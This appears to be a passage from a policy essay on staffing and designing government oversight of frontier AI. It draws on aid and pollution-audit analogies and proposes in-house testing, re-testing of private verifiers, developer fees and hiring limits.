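Random assignment, central payment and re-testing would reduce the number of experts a government needs. If officials re-ran a random fifth of verifiers' tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat, they would have a 20% chance of re-testing any one invented result, and an 89% chance of re-testing at least one if a verifier invented ten.

For the ten models a year in the earlier example, re-running a fifth of the most demanding tests and judging all of them would take roughly 10 to 85 people, compared with 36 to 350 for doing everything. The UK AI Security Institute already has more than 85 technical staff. This approach reduces the number of people needed but not the skill they need, because whoever re-runs a test must be able to run it. Gujarat's board relied on engineering colleges for that skill, and an AI agency could rely on universities if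 developers had to give the universities access.

These methods work less well for AI than for pollution. Auditors and colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, so a large gap between their readings was suspicious. An AI model's results can change with a small difference in the prompt, and the developer may have updated the model between tests. Officials would need a frozen copy of the model, a full record of the original test, and enough experience to tell an honest difference from a false report.

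Random assignment also works best when auditors are interchangeable. METR and Goodfire study different things, so a random draw could send the wrong specialists. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit audits of frontier developers.

The law in Gujarat already specified what to measure and the limits allowed, such as 150 milligrams per cubic metre for particulates. AI has few limits that exact, and new abilities keep requiring new tests. If a verifier honestly ran the wrong tests, it would pass every re-test, and an agency would notice the problem only if its staff could have designed better tests.

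## Which lessons apply to AI oversight, and what designs follow from them?

The main lesson from aid is that outside organisations weaken a government most when they hire people it cannot replace, and this applies to AI too. A rich government can guard against this better than Uganda's could because it can afford replacements. But AI oversight is secretive and its methods change quickly, so an agency could fall behind without anyone noticing. Lawmakers can reduce that risk, mainly by making sure that officials keep running some tests themselves, but every safeguard has drawbacks.

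### Where AI oversight resembles aid

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest published comparison. It examines who designed the evaluations in twelve African AI projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes, and who controlled the computers, money and model access they needed. Africans often supplied data, translations or test questions while outsiders ran the models. The paper concludes that access without control can reproduce dependency. It covers African evaluators and foreign institutions rather than regulators and private verifiers, but some Cambodian health managers described much the same experience under NGO contractors.

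Anton Leicht makes the argument about private verifiers without comparing them to aid. In The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, he warns that private governance would "further atrophy state capacity" because officials would have less reason to understand the technology or stay in touch with experts. He would accept private governance only if the state expanded its own capacity at the same time.

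Few people can do the work in either field, and outside employers pay them more than the government does. But the pay gap is much smaller in AI. METR advertises salaries of up to roughly twice the US federal ceiling, while the UN paid drivers in Afghanistan over 20 times the government wage.

Foundations also pay for much of the independent work on AI, as donors paid for clinics. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that a body watching for AI systems that escape control should get most of its money from philanthropy, because foundations can plan beyond the next election and don't have to protect a national interest. It concedes that this money comes mostly from the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain. Foundations can also change their priorities, as Uganda's donors did when they moved from budget support to projects.

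Donors kept starting new projects outside government systems with no agreed date for ending the practice, and no government has set a date by which its own staff should be able to do what embedded AI assessors now do.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Donors wanted Ugandan children to be healthy, even when their projects hurt the health service. By contrast, an AI company that pays for oversight or gives evaluators access is constrained by that oversight, and may prefer a regulator that understands less. This conflict of interest makes private oversight more likely to erode public regulatory capacity. A scandal could expose the conflict and lead the government to build that capacity, as Enron's collapse did for auditing, but only after the damage was done.

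Public capacity is less likely to erode because most frontier developers work in wealthy countries. The United States could replace every tester it lost to a verifier if Congress chose to pay. Many other governments are already hiring. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that states are building the capacity to evaluate AI faster than they are creating duties for companies to undergo evaluation. Of the 136 legal provisions it counts, 90 involve self-assessment and only 30 allow for an independent third party. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem, because it would create powers without the staff to use them.

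Poorer countries are closer to Uganda's position. Pursuit's *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* cites a 40-country index in which middle-income states trail high-income ones by more than 40 percentage points in their ability to implement AI regulation.

There is also little public capacity for private verifiers to displace. The UK institute began building its team only in November 2023, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* reports that METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They were filling a gap in public capacity, as the Ugandan NGO did in villages without a government health worker.

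This makes an outright loss of capacity less likely but the damage harder to see, because experts an agency never hires don't show up as departures. AI verifiers could also recruit from public bodies not usually thought of as AI regulators, such as cybersecurity agencies, much as the Ugandan NGO seems to have recruited schoolteachers. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most experts in frontier AI safety work for the developers. If verifiers recruited mainly from the developers, governments would have more independent experts to hire later.

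Secrecy makes erosion more likely, because a legislature can't fund an agency to fix problems it never hears about. Ugandan villagers could tell a surveyor whether a health worker had visited, but outsiders rarely learn that a model failed a test or that a verifier missed something. Even findings about public systems can stay hidden. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for risk of harm. The audit found that, in practice, the system detected poverty. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but it was never published, and they could describe the findings only without naming the country.

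The speed of change in AI also makes erosion more likely. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). An agency that stopped testing for a year would miss about six releases from each developer, and its staff would have far more to relearn than a nurse who spent a year in an office. But rapid change also makes catching up easier in one way, because the verifiers' old methods lose their value too.

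AI may reduce the labour that testing requires, which would make erosion of public capacity less likely. If AI agents could write test tasks and read the results, a small agency might repeat work that now takes a large team. But AI agents' poor judgement was a weakness of METR's Hugging Face investigation. The agency would also have to obtain a model, and the best one for the job might belong to the company it is examining.

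For a rich country, a mass departure of testers is probably a smaller danger than an agency that never learns to do the testing itself. A large budget alone won't prevent that, because officials could spend it on reading verifiers' reports.

### A minimum of in-house testing

A law could require the agency to put at least one new frontier model a year through a full set of demanding tests, with its own staff designing some of the tests, running all of them and judging the results. The 737 MAX case supports a legal minimum, because a similar rule could have kept the FAA from gradually delegating so much work to Boeing.

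*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford memo, can help an agency decide which tests to design itself. It compares four arrangements: government builds the test alone, government builds it with contracted experts, outside groups build it with grants, or the AI company builds it. To choose, officials first ask who has the necessary skills, security clearance, access and money. They then ask which of those bodies would be quick and independent enough, and whether the government would notice if the test didn't work.

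Thurnherr and colleagues recommend different test builders even within biology. They would have the government build the test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because the work could require classified information and deep access to the model. For tests of whether a model helps people misuse unclassified biology, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps also make AI companies develop tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for hacking tests that need only an ordinary user's access.

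The memo is about who should design tests, but it also notes that interpreting a test's results may require knowing how the test was developed. This gives officials a reason to design some tests of each important kind. Staff who worked only on classified biology, for example, would get little practice at judging a verifier's report on hacking.

Stein and colleagues collected estimates that testing one model a year in the four most demanding ways would take about 4 to 35 full-time staff. Some of this testing would duplicate verifiers' work. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can build and retain enough expertise, but requiring a government to test at least one model a year would still leave most of the work to the private auditors they favour. The law should require completed tests rather than a number of staff, because an agency could meet a staffing target without testing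 any models.

Kalkar and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the body that licenses verifiers should not also conduct evaluations, because that would create conflicts of interest. An agency might indeed favour verifiers that use its own methods. But the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed the danger of separating testers from the officials with power. A government could put testing and licensing in different offices and require the licensing office to obtain and respond to the testers' written advice.

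### Joint tests and secondments

Officials could also learn by testing alongside verifiers, provided the officials do the central work. In the network's third joint exercise, in July 2025, Singapore and Britain led the testing of AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and its staff are listed as co-authors of the report. But according to the published records, the exercise's leaders ran Kenya's tasks. The leaders also supplied the scoring tools, which were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the last of which Kenya's staff had worked on.

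Kenya's lack of money doesn't fully explain why it has no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises, because Canada has none either. Australia ran its own tests in two of them. The records don't show whether Kenya or Canada chose its role.

Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and having each lead at least one part of the work. In their African cases, evaluators who designed a test without controlling its computers, money and access never gained more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Still, an agency that writes test questions for METR or Apollo Research to run will learn less than one that also runs the tests itself.

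An agency could also place an official on a verifier's team for a few months, or borrow one of the verifier's testers. This would provide the kind of contact that FAA specialists lost when Boeing's managers came between them and the company's engineers. Sending an official would leave the agency without a skilled person for those months, and the placement can lead to a job with the verifier. An official who hopes for such a job may also hesitate to criticise the verifier.

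### Public ownership of evidence and methods

A licence could require verifiers to give the agency their test code, prompts, scoring rules and full logs, along with the right to reuse them. The agency could then repeat a test, or hand it to another verifier if it revoked the first one's licence. This proposal draws on evidence from Liberia, where a ministry that left measurement to others missed a rise in dropouts. Officials should actually collect the files, because under the *Forsham* ruling the public might otherwise be unable to obtain them.

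Some evaluators already intend others to use their methods. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR aims to build protocols that a government, a company's own team or another evaluator could use. The UK institute has published Inspect, a tool for building and running tests.

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest two further rules for AI companies. Companies would publish a redacted report on the tests they develop or run and give public bodies a fuller version. They could also be required to register certain safety tests in advance, so that officials would know about a test even if the company disliked the result.

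Sharing test methods has drawbacks. If test questions leak, developers can train a model on them, making its scores much less informative. Verifiers will also invest less in new tests if rivals get them free. An agency could keep the questions secret and pay verifiers for the methods it shares, but it would still hold an archive of developers' weaknesses that spies would want to steal.

### Fees that pay for public staff

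Developers could pay for the agency as well as for their verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund inspired by the PCAOB and by the fees that drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992. Developers would have to pay into the fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the verifiers. The fund would also cover a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, shared methods and training, public reporting, and administration.

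This funding would make verifiers less dependent on their clients, but none of it is set aside for government testers. The easiest change would be to let agency staff do some of the repeat tests, paid for from the reserve, which would give the agency both income and practice. Evidence for secure funding comes from Cambodia, where poorly funded ministry supervisors missed many of their visits.

Frontier developers could afford the fees. If five of them split a budget the size of the UK AI Security Institute's, about $86 million a year, each would pay about $17 million. A company just inside the FRONTIER Act's top tier would have spent an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI development, and $17 million is about 0.5% of that.

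Fees can also weaken an agency. If it earned money from each model it reviewed, it would have a reason to encourage developers to keep releasing models, so a charge based on company size would be safer. Congress might also cut the agency's public funding by as much as the fees brought in. A law could guard against this by letting the agency collect fees only while its public funding stayed above a set level, though a Congress that wanted to save money could repeal that law.

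### Limits on recruiting from the agency

Since the harm in Uganda depended on whom the NGO hired, a government could forbid licensed verifiers from hiring its testers for a year after they leave government. The ban would also make it harder for officials to favour a future employer. A policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, lists moves between government and industry as one way companies capture their regulators.

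A ban could easily backfire, because many people join an agency expecting to move on. In the earlier staffing example, an agency that hired 8 people a year and lost 35% of its staff annually settled at about 23. Suppose a ban cut the loss to 25% but put off two of the eight recruits:

staff = 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24

The agency would gain one person. If the ban put off only one recruit, the agency would settle at 28. Testers might also go to Anthropic or OpenAI instead, unless the ban covered developers too.

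A rule narrower than a hiring ban would let former officials join a verifier but keep them off cases they had handled. It would also require the verifier to tell the agency before making an offer, so that the agency could try to keep the person. Verifiers could also pay to train new testers, as Deserranno advises NGOs to do where skilled labour is scarce. Training takes years to relieve a shortage, but it adds people to the field, whereas a hiring ban only affects where they work.

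### Dates for taking tasks back

A law could give each delegated task a review date, when the task would return to the agency unless the legislature renewed the arrangement. Connecticut's pilot, under which the state may approve up to five verifiers, would be a good place to try this. The handover of India's HIV programme suggests that the date should be set well in advance.

Work with an end date stops on that date unless a successor takes it over. All twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied ran on temporary resources, and one relied on five short-term sources of computing. None documented a lasting combination of dedicated computers, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. The EU's shortage of notified bodies for medical devices was a similar problem.

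So the agency would have to practise before the date arrived. For example, it could test every third model alongside the verifier for two years and compare the results, much as the FAA and Boeing alternated weeks. But verifiers would find it harder to attract staff and investors if they might lose the work in five years.

Some advocates of public involvement expect the opposite path. Thurnherr and colleagues think governments may need to support outside evaluators for two to four years and could then concentrate on overseeing them. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) want European governments to support a private market while exploring whether to build or expand their own testing. Soder and Oueslati would exempt a developer from outside assessment if it could find no qualified assessor within four weeks. Sending that developer to a public agency instead would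 give officials practice and ensure that its model was assessed. A review could still conclude that a task should stay private, as long as the agency could take it over.

### How to tell within five years

Staff retention would show early whether an agency was losing its experience. In the staffing example, an agency of 40 that loses 20% of its staff a year has about 20 people with at least three years' service. At 35%, it has about 11, even if it hires enough to stay at 40. The agency should also publish where departing staff go, because moves to a verifier, a developer and another ministry each call for a different response.

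A second measure is the share of verifiers' tests that the agency can repeat. Someone outside the agency should draw the sample, because staff may choose easy tests. Staff should have to finish within two months, before the next model arrives. If they could repeat 12 of 20 tests in 2027 and 8 of 20 in 2032, the fall could easily be due to chance because the samples are so small. A fall from 60 of 100 to 40 of 100 would very probably be real, but attempting that many demanding tests would be expensive, so the agency might have to combine several years' results.

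How often the agency overrules verifiers is harder to interpret. Kalkar and colleagues would have officials review a sample of each verifier's work and grade it as accepted, accepted with corrections or materially deficient. An agency that accepts everything may have excellent verifiers, or it may not understand their reports. The planted errors suggested earlier as a check on staff skill would help to separate the two:

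| | Reviewers catch most planted errors | Reviewers miss most planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agency often overrules verifiers | Verifiers' work is probably poor, and the agency notices | The agency may be objecting to the wrong things |
| Agency rarely overrules verifiers | Verifiers' work is probably good | The agency is probably approving work it doesn't understand |

An annual survey could measure legitimacy by asking people whether the agency, a licensed verifier or the developer should decide if a dangerous model may go on sale. The agency could also record how often developers follow its advice without a legal order.

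Governments should start measuring before verifiers become established, which in California and Illinois means early 2027. Comparing each state's technical staff at that point with its staff in 2032 would give some idea of whether California's voluntary licensing or Illinois's compulsory audits did more to build expertise. Researchers would have to allow for California's other reasons to hire AI experts, since most of the leading developers are based there.
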